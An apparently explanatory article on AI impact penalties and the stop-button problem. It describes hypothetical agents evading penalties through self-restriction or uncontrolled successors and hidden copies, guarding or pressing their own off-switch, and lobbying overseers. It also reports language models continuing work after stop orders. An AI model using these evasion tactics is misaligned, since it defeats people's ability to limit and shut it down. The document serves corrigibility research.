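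With an impact unit of 0.001 and a budget of 10 units, N times the unit is 0.01. If the agent expects to stay on and could otherwise attain every auxiliary goal, an action that raises its chance of shutdown by more than one percentage point has a scaled penalty above 1, so the agent will never take it. If a shutdown is already likely, the agent is also penalised for making itself so useful that people decide to keep it running.

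Turner saw this sensitivity as a benefit, because it would discourage the agent from doing anything people might disapprove of. Whether the agent could still work would depend on how often ordinary helpful acts change its chance of shutdown, and neither side had evidence about that. Turner proposed starting with a small N and raising it slowly until the agent became useful. He accepted Abram Demski's objection that greedy people would be tempted to raise it too far.

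### A larger test in SafeLife

The early gridworlds had only dozens of states. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, introduced a much larger test and judged that attainable utility preservation needed further research before anyone could apply it to large, changing worlds. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. An agent moves around creating and destroying cells, and a small disturbance can spread far.

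Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, adapted the method to SafeLife. Their agents earned reward for making grey cells in marked places or for removing red ones. Disturbing existing green patterns did not affect the task reward, but a hidden score measured how much the agents disturbed them.

Billions of states were too many to give each its own random score, so the researchers had the agent wander at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress each view of the grid into a single number. That number served as the only auxiliary goal. The agent spent a million steps learning how well it could pursue this goal. It then usually trained on its task with the penalty for another 3.9 million steps, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. This version left out the scale.

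The results compare the agent with one that used the same learning algorithm and no impact penalty:

| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Making grey cells, easy version | Higher | 28% as many |
| Removing red cells | About equal | About 75% as many |
| Making grey cells, more green patterns | Lower | 63% as many |
| Making grey cells, with new cells appearing at random | 111% as much | 39% as many |

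The penalty did not generally stop the agent from working, and in two tasks the agent earned more reward than one without the penalty. Turner and colleagues suspected that the penalty helped the agent learn faster, but they could not firmly explain why, because they had generated the auxiliary goal without any knowledge of the task.

A simpler penalty on any difference from the starting state reduced side effects more in two of the tasks where nothing changed by itself, but its agents earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, the agent usually earned nothing and wandered erratically.

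Attainable utility preservation penalises changes less if the agent can reverse them. Turner and colleagues proved that if the agent can get from one state to another and back in at most k steps each way, its attainable utility for any goal differs between the two states by at most 1 − γᵏ of the largest possible value. With their discount factor of γ = 0.97, that limit is about 26 per cent for k = 10. The agent could therefore move a crate out of its way and incur only a fairly small penalty.

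When Turner and colleagues raised the final λ to 0.5, the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. They explained that if the penalty for side effects becomes too large, the agent has no time to adapt its behaviour and avoids the penalty by choosing the no-op. The agent had not disabled itself, but SafeLife has no off-switch, so the experiment provides no evidence about how an agent with this penalty would respond to shutdown at that scale.

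Other results show that researchers understood little about choosing auxiliary goals. Adding goals had helped in the gridworlds, but in SafeLife one goal worked well and four or eight worked poorly. Side effects also tended to increase when the agent trained on more levels, although for every number of levels tested, the penalised agent caused fewer than the unpenalised one, even with the method's worst settings.

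### Language models and separate safety goals

More recent proposals keep parts of the method but change what they measure. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* uses a version based on the agent's beliefs, for worlds the agent can only partly observe. This impact penalty is one of five goals ranked in strict order of priority. The other four are deferring to people, preserving their access to the off-switch, telling the truth and earning a bounded task reward. Because other goals cover deference and access to the switch, the penalty no longer has to protect the off-switch by itself.

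*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adapts the penalty to language models. It replaces the attainable utilities with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller models. Each overseer scores the proposed action and a designated safe action, and the penalty is again the sum of the absolute differences between the two scores. The system raises λ after each violation and lowers it after each safe step, to keep violations near the designer's target.

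One test used text-based adventure games in which players can get ahead by harming or deceiving others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the actions, and five instances of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers, each concerned with a different ethical question. The safe action was whichever available move had the fewest ethical violations. In one of the games, the averages over ten runs of 100 steps were:

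| Setting | Violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the safe action | 0% | 35.0 |

At the loosest target, the agent earned about as much as it did without a penalty and committed far fewer violations. It earned less under stricter targets. In a separate coding test, weaker models also kept the rate of deliberately flawed code from a stronger agent close to the targets.

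A proof shows that above some value of the penalty weight λ, the agent always chooses the safe action, provided that there are finitely many states and actions and that every action except the safe one has a penalty above zero. If an action scores 3 points more than the safe one and has a penalty of 2, the agent prefers the safe one once λ exceeds 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5. The threshold for the whole system is the largest such ratio across all states and actions.

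The proof applies to whatever action the designer designates as safe. If that action is to wait or to ask a person, a cautious agent keeps its abilities. But the overseers' scores don't have to measure those abilities, so the penalty doesn't automatically discourage self-shutdown as Turner's does. If the designer chose shutdown as the safe action, a high enough λ would make the agent switch itself off in every state.

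## Agents that restrict themselves while the work goes on

Most of the self-disabling agents described so far break something, give up their work or end the run. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (Armstrong, 2020) uses a small world with two buttons to show how an agent can disable itself and still get its job done. The agent gives up only the abilities that the penalty counts, then finishes the task itself or leaves it to another machine.

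### A red button eight turns away

The task reward is 1 point the first time any robot steps onto a blue button. The impact penalty depends on the robot's ability to reach a red button, which the designer treats as a stand-in for power. Stepping on the red button does no harm. This is attainable utility preservation with a single auxiliary goal, worth 1 point the first time any robot steps onto the red button.

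A robot that is d turns from the red button has an attainable utility of γᵈ. It starts 8 turns away, which at a discount factor of 0.95 gives 0.95⁸, or about 0.66. Nothing in this world moves unless the robot does something, so the value under the inaction baseline stays at 0.66. Armstrong began with a penalty that counts only gains:

penalty = max(0, γᵈ − γ⁸)

The robot incurs no penalty if it stays at least 8 turns away from the red button. At 4 turns the penalty is 0.15 per step, and beside the button it is 0.29. The direct route to the blue button takes 9 turns and runs past the red one. A winding corridor takes 28 turns and never brings the robot close enough to incur the penalty. The task is worth 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.63 by the direct route and 0.95²⁸ ≈ 0.24 by the corridor.

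On the direct route, the robot has to pass through every distance from 7 turns down to 1. If later penalties are discounted like later rewards, the penalties add up to at least 0.84, so a penalty factor λ of 0.5 is enough to send the robot down the corridor. The robot then accepts a lower task reward to avoid gaining power, as the designer wants.

Now suppose the robot can permanently remove its own ability to turn. It can still walk straight to the blue button. It passes the red button on the way but could not step onto it even if it tried, so its attainable utility for the red button never rises. If the change takes no time, the totals at λ = 1 are:

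| How the robot gets to the blue button | Task reward | Penalty for gains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Direct route, able to turn | 0.63 | At least 0.84 | −0.21 or less |
| Direct route, unable to turn | 0.63 | 0 | 0.63 |

The penalty was supposed to limit what the robot can do, but it now limits only what the robot does. More generally, Armstrong pointed out that if a penalty depends on an agent's possible future actions, the agent can evade it by restricting those actions. It can do this physically, in its own program, or simply by closing off a possibility. Raising λ doesn't help, because the restricted robot scores 0.63 at any λ.

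A penalty on losses would apply to this particular trick, because a robot that can never reach the red button has lost all 0.66 of its attainable utility and would be penalized for that loss at every step. To avoid a penalty on both gains and losses, the robot needs a restriction that keeps its measured ability close to 0.66, and a successor makes such fine adjustments easier.

### Leaving the work to a successor

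Suppose the robot can build a successor, which Armstrong calls a subagent, and send it along the direct route. This is better than taking the corridor if building takes fewer than 19 turns. If building takes ten turns, the successor presses the blue button on turn 19 and the task is worth 0.38.

When the successor passes one turn away from the red button, its own attainable utility for that button would be 0.95 if it could choose where to go. The original robot is still at its starting point, 8 turns away, with an attainable utility of 0.66. The penalty stays at zero because it depends only on the original robot's attainable utility.

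This works only if the robot can't control the successor. If the successor would obey an order to step onto the red button, the robot could have the button pressed in one turn. Its own attainable utility would then be 0.95, and it would incur the penalty. Building a machine that it can't redirect has the same effect on the measurement as giving up the ability to turn, because in both cases something passes close to the red button and the robot can't make use of that.

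An obvious fix is to measure what the robot and its successor could achieve together if both pursued the red button. That total is never lower than the robot's own, and here it would be 0.95. But the designer would have to define in advance what counts as a successor. Armstrong pointed out that the robot could roll a boulder down the corridor instead. A boulder's momentum fixes its path, so it makes little sense to ask how well it could pursue the red button. The same is largely true of a machine with a fixed program.

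In Armstrong's original layout, a one-way door in front of the blue button keeps the end of the corridor from counting as close to the red button. Without the door, the robot incurs a penalty whichever way it walks. It can still avoid that penalty by building a successor to walk for it while it stays at home, so this can bring a lower penalty than any other way of pressing the blue button.

The successor does face one restriction. It can go near the red button but must not press it. If the successor is going to step onto the button, the original robot can get the button pressed just by waiting, so the robot's attainable utility rises towards 1 as the successor approaches. Armstrong compared this to the penalty for changing any of a long list of assorted quantities, which discourages an AI from changing things but not from being able to change them.

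He sharpened the difference with a red button that counts only if a robot stays on it for an odd number of turns. A successor with a fixed program can cross the button by pausing on it for one extra turn. The original robot can't cross it without a penalty, because once there it could choose to stay for an odd number of turns.

*Appendix*, an earlier post by Armstrong on how a subagent could get powerful, uses the measurement to detect something more serious than passing near a harmless button. A long corridor leads to the blue button, and alcoves along it permanently give any robot that enters them the power to teleport. The robot can reach the red button only by teleporting, so its attainable utility for that button shows how close it is to gaining the power. The robot starts two moves from an alcove. When it acts alone, it zigzags down the corridor to stay exactly two moves from the nearest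 alcove, and the penalty works as intended.

The robot can build a successor and stay where it is while the successor enters an alcove and teleports to the blue button. The robot is still two moves from an alcove and its measured ability hasn't changed, but there is now a machine that can go anywhere. An agent can therefore have a high impact even when its measured ability is low.

If the penalty counts only gains in the robot's abilities, the original robot can even help its successor dismantle it. A dismantled robot has no abilities left to penalize. It has destroyed itself, as a robot with an empowerment penalty might, but its successor goes on working.

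### When the robot has to give up its legs

A penalty on lost abilities gives a different result. Armstrong moved the red button to 15 turns from the start, which makes the robot's attainable utility 0.95¹⁵, or about 0.46. He also had the successor start without legs, so the robot must give its own legs to the successor.

Without legs, the robot can't reach the red button. Unless the successor will press that button for it, its attainable utility drops to zero and it incurs a penalty of 0.46 at every step. At λ = 1, three steps of this penalty add up to more than the blue button could be worth.

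The successor can't repair the loss by pressing the red button within 15 turns either. The button works only once, so nobody can earn anything from it afterwards, and the robot's attainable utility is again zero while the baseline is still 0.46. The robot therefore can't avoid the penalty by crippling itself to build an independent machine.

The robot can still give its legs to a successor that obeys it. Since the robot could order the successor to the red button at any time, it has kept its measured ability. It then orders the successor to the blue button. Armstrong concluded that a penalty on losses still works when successors are possible, because the robot really has kept the power that the penalty protects.

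An agent thus benefits from a successor it doesn't control if the penalty is on gains, but needs one it does control if the penalty is on losses. If the penalty counts both, the robot needs just enough control over its successor to keep its attainable utility unchanged. In the world where the red button is 8 turns away, a robot that has given up its legs could rely on a successor that would obey an order to go to the button but would always take exactly 8 turns to get there. The robot's attainable utility would stay at 0.66, so there would be no gain or loss to penalise.

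A real penalty might include many auxiliary goals, and the successor would then have to keep the robot's attainable utility steady for all of them. Armstrong acknowledged that these constraints would be heavy, but he thought a capable agent could probably still meet them because it would have far more options than a robot on a grid. The agent also wouldn't need to bring the penalty to zero, only below what it would incur by doing the work itself.

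### Results by penalty and baseline

Armstrong summarised his findings by asking whether a successor would neutralise each kind of penalty:

| What the penalty counts | Stepwise inaction baseline | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the world, whoever causes them | Yes | No |
| The agent's lost abilities | Yes | No |
| The agent's gained abilities | Yes | Mostly |

The stepwise baseline fails in every row because an agent that does nothing incurs no penalty. Once the successor exists, the original agent can stay idle for the rest of the run, and nothing the successor does adds to the penalty. The designer has to rely on penalties the agent incurs while building the successor, and the agent may be able to avoid those.

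Turner and colleagues' full method simulates several steps of inaction after each choice. This makes evasion harder because the original agent will be idle after building a successor, so the simulated future matches the actual one and the successor can't behave well only in the simulation. Armstrong concluded that this amounts to an inaction baseline that starts when the agent builds the successor. When a commenter disputed this, Armstrong answered that the two are the same for an agent that never acts again.

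Armstrong judged that a successor would mostly neutralise attainable utility preservation under an inaction baseline, but not relative reachability or the penalty on assorted quantities. Attainable utility preservation is meant to limit an agent's power, and a successor defeats that purpose. Relative reachability is meant to preserve enough of an agent's power for it to reach many states, and a successor doesn't take that power away.

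These arguments assume an ideal planner that knows exactly how its world works. Armstrong didn't train any agents, so his table shows which incentives exist but not how often a learning algorithm would find them. One commenter doubted that an agent would ever be in a position to build a successor, because a designer would start with a high penalty and lower it only until the agent did something useful. Armstrong replied that a capable AI has enormous potential power from the start, and that the penalty is supposed to keep it from turning that potential into actual power.

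He also described an extreme case in which the original agent sits sealed inside its successor and never says anything. The successor has promised to obey the agent in certain circumstances that will never arise, which keeps the agent's measured ability at the level the penalty requires. The successor is in effect the same AI with fewer restrictions, and it can gather a great deal of power.

### Turner's reply

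A commenter on Armstrong's post traced the loophole to the comparison with doing nothing. Once a successor is at work, the agent's attainable utility is high even if the agent stays idle, so its next action adds little. But removing the comparison would give the agent a reason to stop people from becoming too good at the auxiliary goals. The commenter thought the penalty does not distinguish between people and successors.

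The commenter then asked who is responsible when a couple's son breaks a vase. People settle such questions with elaborate rules that depend on the child's age and many other things. The commenter expected that a robust impact measure would likewise have to include many specific facts about its surroundings.

Turner disagreed, saying that simple measures had already worked in complex environments and that responsibility was a "red herring". In his account, an AI causes catastrophes because it gains power over people, so a designer who prevents that gain doesn't need to decide who is responsible. This is a fair argument for measuring power, but it doesn't show that attainable utility measures power accurately. SafeLife, the method's largest test, did not examine successors.

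In reply to *Appendix*, Turner agreed that an agent can make the formal measurement of its power "stop tracking the actual powers" it has. He thought this was the main open problem in impact measurement.

Turner had already suggested one safeguard for his 2018 version, a filter that would reject any action that doesn't improve the agent's ability to achieve its own goal. Such actions suggest that the agent is trying to get round the penalty. In Armstrong's world, the filter would stop the robot from removing its ability to turn, since that brings it no closer to the blue button. But it would also reject the first steps into the winding corridor, because they lengthen the robot's shortest route to the button, so the robot couldn't take the cautious route that the penalty was meant to encourage. Turner acknowledged that the filter might be too strict.

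### A penalty on getting better at the task

Later in 2020, Turner tried replacing the auxiliary goals with the agent's own task. He reasoned that an agent gains power to do better at its task, so the designer should penalise it for becoming more able to do that task. An agent can hold down its measured ability to press a red button while it gains power for other purposes, but it can't do the same with its own task, because it would have no reason to build a successor that kept its prospects at that task low.

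After several changes, his penalty was:

penalty = λ × max(V(after action) − V(after no-op), 0) / (V(now) − Q(no-op))

V is the highest total task reward the agent can expect from a given moment on. The numerator is how much more the action improves the agent's later prospects than waiting would. It leaves out any reward earned at the current step, so the agent isn't penalized just for completing its task. It also ignores losses, so the agent can choose a less effective but safer plan. The denominator is what the agent would lose by idling for one step, and dividing by it keeps the penalty from shrinking as the agent becomes more powerful.

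Turner tried this formula in the gridworld where an agent can disable its off-switch. The simplest version of attainable utility preservation had disabled the switch at any λ up to 1. The revised version disabled it only at λ up to 0.125.

Victoria Krakovna objected that the new penalty directly opposes the task reward. Depending on λ, she expected the agent either to do nothing or to pursue its task as if there were no penalty. Her prediction holds in Armstrong's world. Each step towards the blue button improves the robot's prospects by about as much as idling for a step would reduce them, so each of the first eight steps brings a penalty of about λ. With discounting, these penalties outweigh the reward once λ exceeds about 0.09. The robot stays put above that value and walks straight past the red button below it, so no value of λ makes it take the corridor.

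Krakovna also argued that such a penalty can't prevent side effects even in principle. She imagined an AI that earns its reward by designing new viruses in a laboratory. The penalty would apply to reading biology textbooks, since that would make the AI better at its task, but not to letting a virus escape and cause a pandemic, as long as the escape didn't increase the AI's future rewards.

Turner said he had been concerned with superintelligent systems, where he thought the main danger was power-seeking. He conceded that the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah and others had given good arguments that his equations didn't work as well as he had hoped. He still thought there might be a better way to express the idea of doing a task without becoming more able to do it.

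The revision didn't close Armstrong's loophole either. Doing nothing still carries no penalty, so an agent that has built a successor can avoid all later penalties by staying idle. Armstrong argued that the agent could also avoid penalties while building the successor, by arranging things so that pausing the work would leave it with the same prospects as continuing. No step would then register as a gain over doing nothing. Another commenter had raised a similar problem with the 2018 version.

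Armstrong attributed the problem to the agent's freedom to restrict its own future actions, which changes what V measures. Turner largely agreed, and wondered whether some design could remove the incentive. He thought the problem was probably harder than earlier ones because none of his changes had solved it, but he didn't take this as strong evidence that it was unsolvable. People had often said that a flaw would defeat the method, and he had usually fixed it by changing a detail of the design.

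### Persuasion and later proposals

In their 2023 review, Naiff and Goel restated Armstrong's result, saying that an agent can use a successor to avoid a penalty for increasing its abilities, but not a penalty for reducing them. They repeated his condition that the agent must not control the successor, and judged the remaining restrictions too loose to stop the agent from gaining power.

They also saw successors as one symptom of a wider problem, since an agent could instead persuade a person to do its work. A rule against building machines would therefore not close the loophole. In Armstrong's world, a person who agreed to walk to the blue button but wouldn't take further orders would affect the robot's measured ability no more than the successor does.

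Naiff and Goel were less confident than Armstrong that relative reachability still works when an agent builds a successor. The successor doesn't defeat the measure directly, but it lets the agent gain power. A powerful agent has so many possible actions that it can change the world greatly and still reach the states it could reach before. They thought a penalty on assorted quantities would suffer less from this problem, because it applies to the state of the world regardless of who changed it.

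No later design is known to keep a penalty on an agent's own abilities accurate when the agent can restrict itself. Nayebi's framework ranks other safety goals above its impact penalty. That penalty extends attainable utility preservation, so self-restriction may well lower it too. The agent's safety would then depend on the higher-ranked goals.

In the 2026 adaptation for language models, the penalty comes from overseers who score each proposed action. They could object to building a successor or removing a safeguard even if the agent's measured abilities stayed the same. But they would have to recognise the action's purpose, and its harmful effects might not appear until much later.

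## The stop-button problem: why an agent may press its own button

No impact penalty described so far closes every loophole, so a designer will also want a way to stop the agent by hand. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) asked what goals an agent would need for a stop button to work. The agent will resist being shut down if it values shutdown too little, and will press the button itself if it values shutdown too much. An agent that presses its own button behaves much like one that cuts its motor to escape an impact penalty, but the two problems are not identical, and a fix for one may not fix the other.

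### Five requirements

Soares and colleagues studied agents that have a *utility function*, a rule that gives every possible course of events a number, and that choose the action with the highest expected number. In their model, the agent acts once, sees whether anyone has pressed its button, and then acts again. The programmers have written a normal utility function for the job and a shutdown utility function that rewards stopping. They want to combine the two so that:

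1. the agent shuts down if someone presses the button;
2. it gains nothing by preventing a press;
3. it gains nothing by pressing the button itself or causing someone else to press it;
4. it builds successors only if they obey shutdown commands too;
5. it otherwise pursues its normal goal.

A simple machine meets these requirements with a few lines of code. The difficulty begins when an agent is capable enough to consider deleting that code, blocking the button, talking its programmers out of pressing it, or building a machine without one. The usual explanation for why it might do so, given in Arbital's *Shutdown problem*, is that an AI whose only goal is to bring someone coffee can't bring it once it is off. Soares and colleagues used the button as a small model of correction in general, and did not expect anyone to install one based on their formulas.

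They also considered penalizing the agent for deceiving the programmers or blocking the button, but thought this was a poor approach. The agent would still gain from staying on, so it would look for a method that the definitions of "deceiving" and "blocking" had missed. They compared this to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns the bread. Armstrong's robot exploited the same kind of gap when it gave up its ability to turn so that it could walk past the red button without a penalty.

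### What being stopped is worth

Suppose an agent expects 10 points from its task, and there is a 30 per cent chance that someone will stop it before it earns any of them. It could make sure that nobody presses the button, or it could press the button itself. Either would cost 1 point of effort. Its expected score depends on how many points the designer has given for being stopped:

| Points for being stopped | Leaves the button alone | Guards the button | Presses the button | Best choice |
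|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 9 | −1 | Guard it |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 | Leave it alone |
| 20 | 13 | 9 | 19 | Press it |

Soares and colleagues proved both failures in general. If the points for being stopped are low enough, the agent will take any given action that makes a press less likely, even if it hinders the task. If the points are high enough, the agent will also do worse at the task to make a press more likely. An agent that can't reach its own button might then do harm on purpose so that its alarmed programmers press it.

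With an effort of 1 point, the designer has some room for error, because the agent leaves the button alone at any value between about 6.7 and 11.4. If the effort falls to 0.1 points, that range shrinks to between 9.7 and 10.1. A more capable agent can presumably interfere with less effort, so the designer has to be more exact with such an agent, and a mistake also matters more.

The right value also changes as the agent works. Say the designer has chosen exactly 10 and the effort is 0.1 points. If the agent discovers that its task is worth 10.5, guarding the button scores 10.4 and leaving it alone scores 10.35. If the task turns out to be worth 9.5, pressing the button scores 9.9 and leaving it alone scores 9.65. Soares and colleagues made the same point with an agent that wins the lottery and so gains a reason to stay on.

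*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) simulates an agent that runs a car factory. The agent earns 2 points for every petrol car until the public presses a button to end petrol production, after which only electric cars earn points. The public will press the button at the end of step 6 unless the agent gives up some production to lobby for an earlier or later date. When electric cars earned 1.5 points each, the agent delayed the press until step 9. At 2.5 points, it brought the press forward to step 5. It refrained from lobbying only when electric cars earned exactly 2 points, the same as petrol cars.

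### Paying the agent what it would lose

The agent can calculate the value of shutdown, which a designer can't keep resetting by hand. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. A clever AI would take control of the detonator first, but it would have no reason to if it expected the same value whether or not the explosives went off.

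Armstrong let a random event decide whether the AI is destroyed. For worlds in which the event happens, he adjusted the AI's utility by subtracting the average for those worlds and adding the average for worlds in which it doesn't, so that the two groups have equal averages. He proved that the agent's decisions before the event then no longer depend on how probable the event is. To make this correction, the designer needs access to the utility function but doesn't need to know anything else about the AI's goal.

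Soares and colleagues adapted the idea to a button that people press:

value if nobody presses = N

value if someone presses = S + f

f = E(N | no press) − E(S | press)

N is the score under the normal utility function, S is the score under the shutdown function, and E is the value the agent expects. If the task is worth 10 points and stopping is worth 3, the correction f is 7, so a press is worth 10 in total. If the agent comes to expect 50 points from the task, f rises to 47. After a press, nothing the agent does can change f, so it maximises S and shuts down. Before a press, the agent won't give up any points merely to change the chance that the button gets pressed.

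That appears to meet the first three requirements, but Soares and colleagues found two faults. One concerns successors. Suppose the agent is about to write software for construction machinery, and software that obeys the stop button takes slightly longer to write. Machinery that keeps running after a press would be a disaster, which the shutdown function scores at −1,000:

| Software | N | S after a press | f | Total after a press |
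|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the button | 9.9 | 0 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Ignores the button | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

The correction cancels the entire penalty for the disaster. An agent that follows this rule would write software that nobody can stop in order to avoid losing a tenth of a point. A worse disaster would not deter it, because the correction would grow with the penalty.

The other fault gives the agent a reason to press its own button. Because f makes a press worth as much as the average future without one, the agent judges its plans only by the futures without a press. Soares and colleagues imagined a coin toss worth 10 points for heads and nothing for tails. Watching the coin is worth 5 on average. But the agent could build a small mechanical arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. Heads is then the only result without a press, so the agent values this plan at 10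 and builds the arm, which shuts it down half the time.

The agent might take gambles with odds far worse than even and arrange its own shutdown in every case but the best. If it can't reach the button, it may commit itself to doing damage whenever it is unlucky, so that people stop it. This trick doesn't work with Armstrong's original event, because he preferred something like a quantum measurement, which the agent can't link to a coin toss. A stop button is useful only if people press it in response to what is happening, and the agent exploits that dependence.

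A related scheme fails in the same way. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes an agent that gives its normal goal a fixed weight of 75 per cent and its shutdown goal 25 per cent, whatever the true chance that the button is pressed. The agent can't raise its score by changing that chance. But if an asteroid is very likely to hit the Earth, the agent can take control of the button and commit to pressing it if the asteroid hits. The button then stays unpressed only in futures where the asteroid misses, and the agent still gives those futures 75 per cent of the weight.

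Holtman had the agent make the calculation at the moment of the press. His correction gives the agent a reward equal to what it could still have earned from then on. After the coin has landed tails, there is no reward left to earn, so a press gives none and the mechanical arm is no better than watching. In the car factory, an agent with this correction did no lobbying at any of the lobbying strengths he reported, which ranged from shifting the press by a fifth of a step to shifting it by five steps.

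Holtman also thought the problem with successors came partly from Soares and colleagues' model, in which nothing can alter the agent's utility function. When he made the function part of the world, where the agent could damage it, the agent had a reason to protect its shutdown goal as long as the button might be pressed. He proved that his design meets all five requirements in a large class of simulated worlds, but it can fail outside that class. When a visitor offered the agent extra cars to give up its correction, it refused four cars but accepted six, then went back to lobbying.

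Even the improved agent is only indifferent to its button, so a slight advantage can lead it to press or disable it. In Holtman's simulation, the agent left the button alone when touching it reduced that step's production by 1 per cent, but pressed or disabled it when touching it raised production by 1 per cent. Holtman proposed building the machine so that tampering always puts the agent at some disadvantage, which he thought would usually be easy.

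Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, was less sure that it would be. A capable system might find another use for the parts of its shutdown mechanism. Carey analysed small games in which an AI has a 10 per cent chance of having a programming error that reverses a sign in its reward. In half of the cases with this error, it leads to a loss of 50 points unless people can stop the AI. That loss lowers the average by 2.5 points, and no outcome is worth more than 2.

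| How the AI treats shutdown | What happens | Average result for people |
|---|---|---|
| Decides for itself whether to obey | The faulty AI ignores the order | Below 0 |
| Must obey at the button and can't avoid it | The faulty AI stops | 0.9 |
| Must obey at the button but can avoid it | The faulty AI goes round it | Below 0 |
| Gets a large reward for stopping | Sound and faulty AIs both stop | 0 |
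| Gets a matching reward; avoiding the button costs a little | The faulty AI stops | Above 0 |
| Gets a matching reward; avoiding the button gains a little | The faulty AI goes round it | Below 0 |

The large reward protects people from the faulty AI, but it also makes the fault-free one useless. The matching reward is a simple form of utility indifference, and a tiny loss or gain determines whether it works. A designer could try to keep the AI exactly indifferent, but then its goal would no longer determine what it does. Carey considered having the AI ask a person whenever two options tie. Since every choice would tie with shutting down, the AI would have to ask in every state with a button, and its autonomy would be of little use.

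### Saying what "off" means

The correction term also assumes that the programmers can write a shutdown utility function, which is hard. Suppose an agent's score is the probability that it will still be off in ten years. Switching off its computer might give 95 per cent, because someone could turn the computer on again. Destroying the computer might give 99 per cent, and destroying every factory that could replace it 99.9 per cent. An agent that maximises this score takes the most destructive option it can manage, even if the person who pressed the button only wanted it to pause for an hour. Arbital mentions an AI that takes over all the matter in the universe to make sure it stays shut down.

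The same score may not count a copy of the agent running elsewhere as a failure if the shutdown function refers only to the original machine. Until someone presses the button, the normal goal gives the agent a reason to hide such a copy, since the copy could finish the task after the original stops.

Shutdown is harder to specify when the agent is in the middle of a task. Soares and colleagues asked what an agent should do if it receives a shutdown order halfway through constructing a building. If it drops control of the heavy machinery at once, it could endanger people nearby. If it has to take down everything it has built, parts of the agent must stay active for hours or days. If it must first dispose of dangerous materials, it has to decide how far to go. The designer also cannot require the agent to preserve its ability to shut down above all else, because it might then use enormous resources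 to repeatedly check that ability.

Arbital's *Utility indifference* suggests that the agent should end its tasks in a way that minimises their further impact, and then stay in a state where its decisions have little effect. This is in effect an impact penalty that begins when someone presses the button. Like other impact penalties, it needs a baseline and a measure of deviation, and it can go wrong in the same ways. For instance, if it covers only the agent's own abilities, the hidden copy incurs no penalty. People do want the agent to disable itself here, but only after it has ended its tasks safely, for example by putting down the vase.

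### How the two problems are related

A stop button and an impact penalty both need an agent that lets people shut it down but doesn't seek shutdown itself. With a stop button, the agent seeks shutdown if the designer sets the reward for it too high. An impact penalty includes no reward for shutdown, but the agent still has a reason to seek it, because being off carries no penalty or a smaller one than staying on.

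In the simplest case, an impact penalty and a reward for being off give the agent the same incentive. Suppose the task is worth 10 points, being off is worth 0, and penalties build up for as long as the agent runs. If the penalties total 14 points, staying on is worth −4, so the agent does better to press its button. An agent with no impact penalty and a reward of 14 points for being off faces the same 4-point difference. If the penalties total only 6 points, staying on is worth 4, so the agent has a reason to guard the button. A cautious designer who keeps raising the penalty weight β therefore moves the agent from guarding its button to pressing it. The agent is indifferent only when the penalties total 10 points.

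The agent described by Martin and colleagues, which receives only negative rewards until it dies, is at the far end of that range. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) counts this agent among those that don't resist shutdown, but notes that it would shut down instead of doing anything useful.

If the agent can idle without a penalty, as it can under attainable utility preservation, staying on is never worth less than 0, so the agent gains nothing by switching off. The designer of an impact penalty therefore has to compare being off with doing nothing as well as with doing the task.

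Utility indifference could remove one way of escaping a penalty. If staying on is worth −4, the correction makes a press worth −4 too, so the agent gains nothing by pressing its button. But the correction applies only to a press, and an impact penalty may be defined without reference to a button. The designer would have to list in advance every other way a robot can disable itself and write a separate correction for each.

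Soares and colleagues' theorems show that even a perfect button would help little. They proved that, until someone presses the button, an agent with the correction follows its normal utility function exactly as if nobody ever would. If that function includes a penalty on empowerment, a robot will still break the vase or cut its motor at the same values of β as before. It would still obey the button, at least while it could receive the signal.

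An impact penalty that works as intended may still not solve the stop-button problem. For example, relative reachability discourages a robot from cutting its motor but can still let it disable its off-switch.

Successors are a problem for both approaches. The correction term cancels the harm that a successor would do after the button is pressed, and a penalty on the agent's own abilities may not count that harm at all.

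### Testing other answers from both sides

Any proposed solution has to prevent an agent from either blocking or causing its own shutdown. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven present-day language models and found that, in 0.8 to 3.6 per cent of cases, depending on the type of task, they kept working after an order to stop.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, leaves the ban on causing shutdown out of his own definition of the problem. He sees nothing wrong with an agent encouraging people to stop it if its actions would lead to a catastrophe. That exception is sensible, but it doesn't cover an agent that stops to avoid a penalty. Such an agent stops whether or not its work is dangerous, and may leave the work in a more dangerous state than before.

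#### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot whose goal is to do what is best for a person, though it isn't told exactly what that is. The robot has a plan, which it can carry out at once, or it can switch itself off, or it can announce the plan and wait for the person to allow it or press the off-switch. If it waits, it can learn from the person's decision.

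Suppose the plan is worth either 10 points or −10 to the person, and being off is worth 0. The person knows which it is. For simplicity, the last two columns assume that the person makes the wrong decision one time in five:

| Chance that the plan is good | Act at once | Switch itself off | Wait, person never errs | Wait, person errs 20% of the time | Best choice if the person errs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
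| 90% | 8 | 0 | 9 | 7 | Act at once |
| 60% | 2 | 0 | 6 | 4 | Wait |
| 40% | −2 | 0 | 4 | 2 | Wait |
| 10% | −8 | 0 | 1 | −1 | Switch itself off |

If the person never errs, waiting has the highest score in every row. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting is then never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks its plan could be either good or bad. The robot neither disables its off-switch nor uses it, so it passes both parts of the test. It also has a positive reason to leave the decision to the person, which utility indifference never provides.

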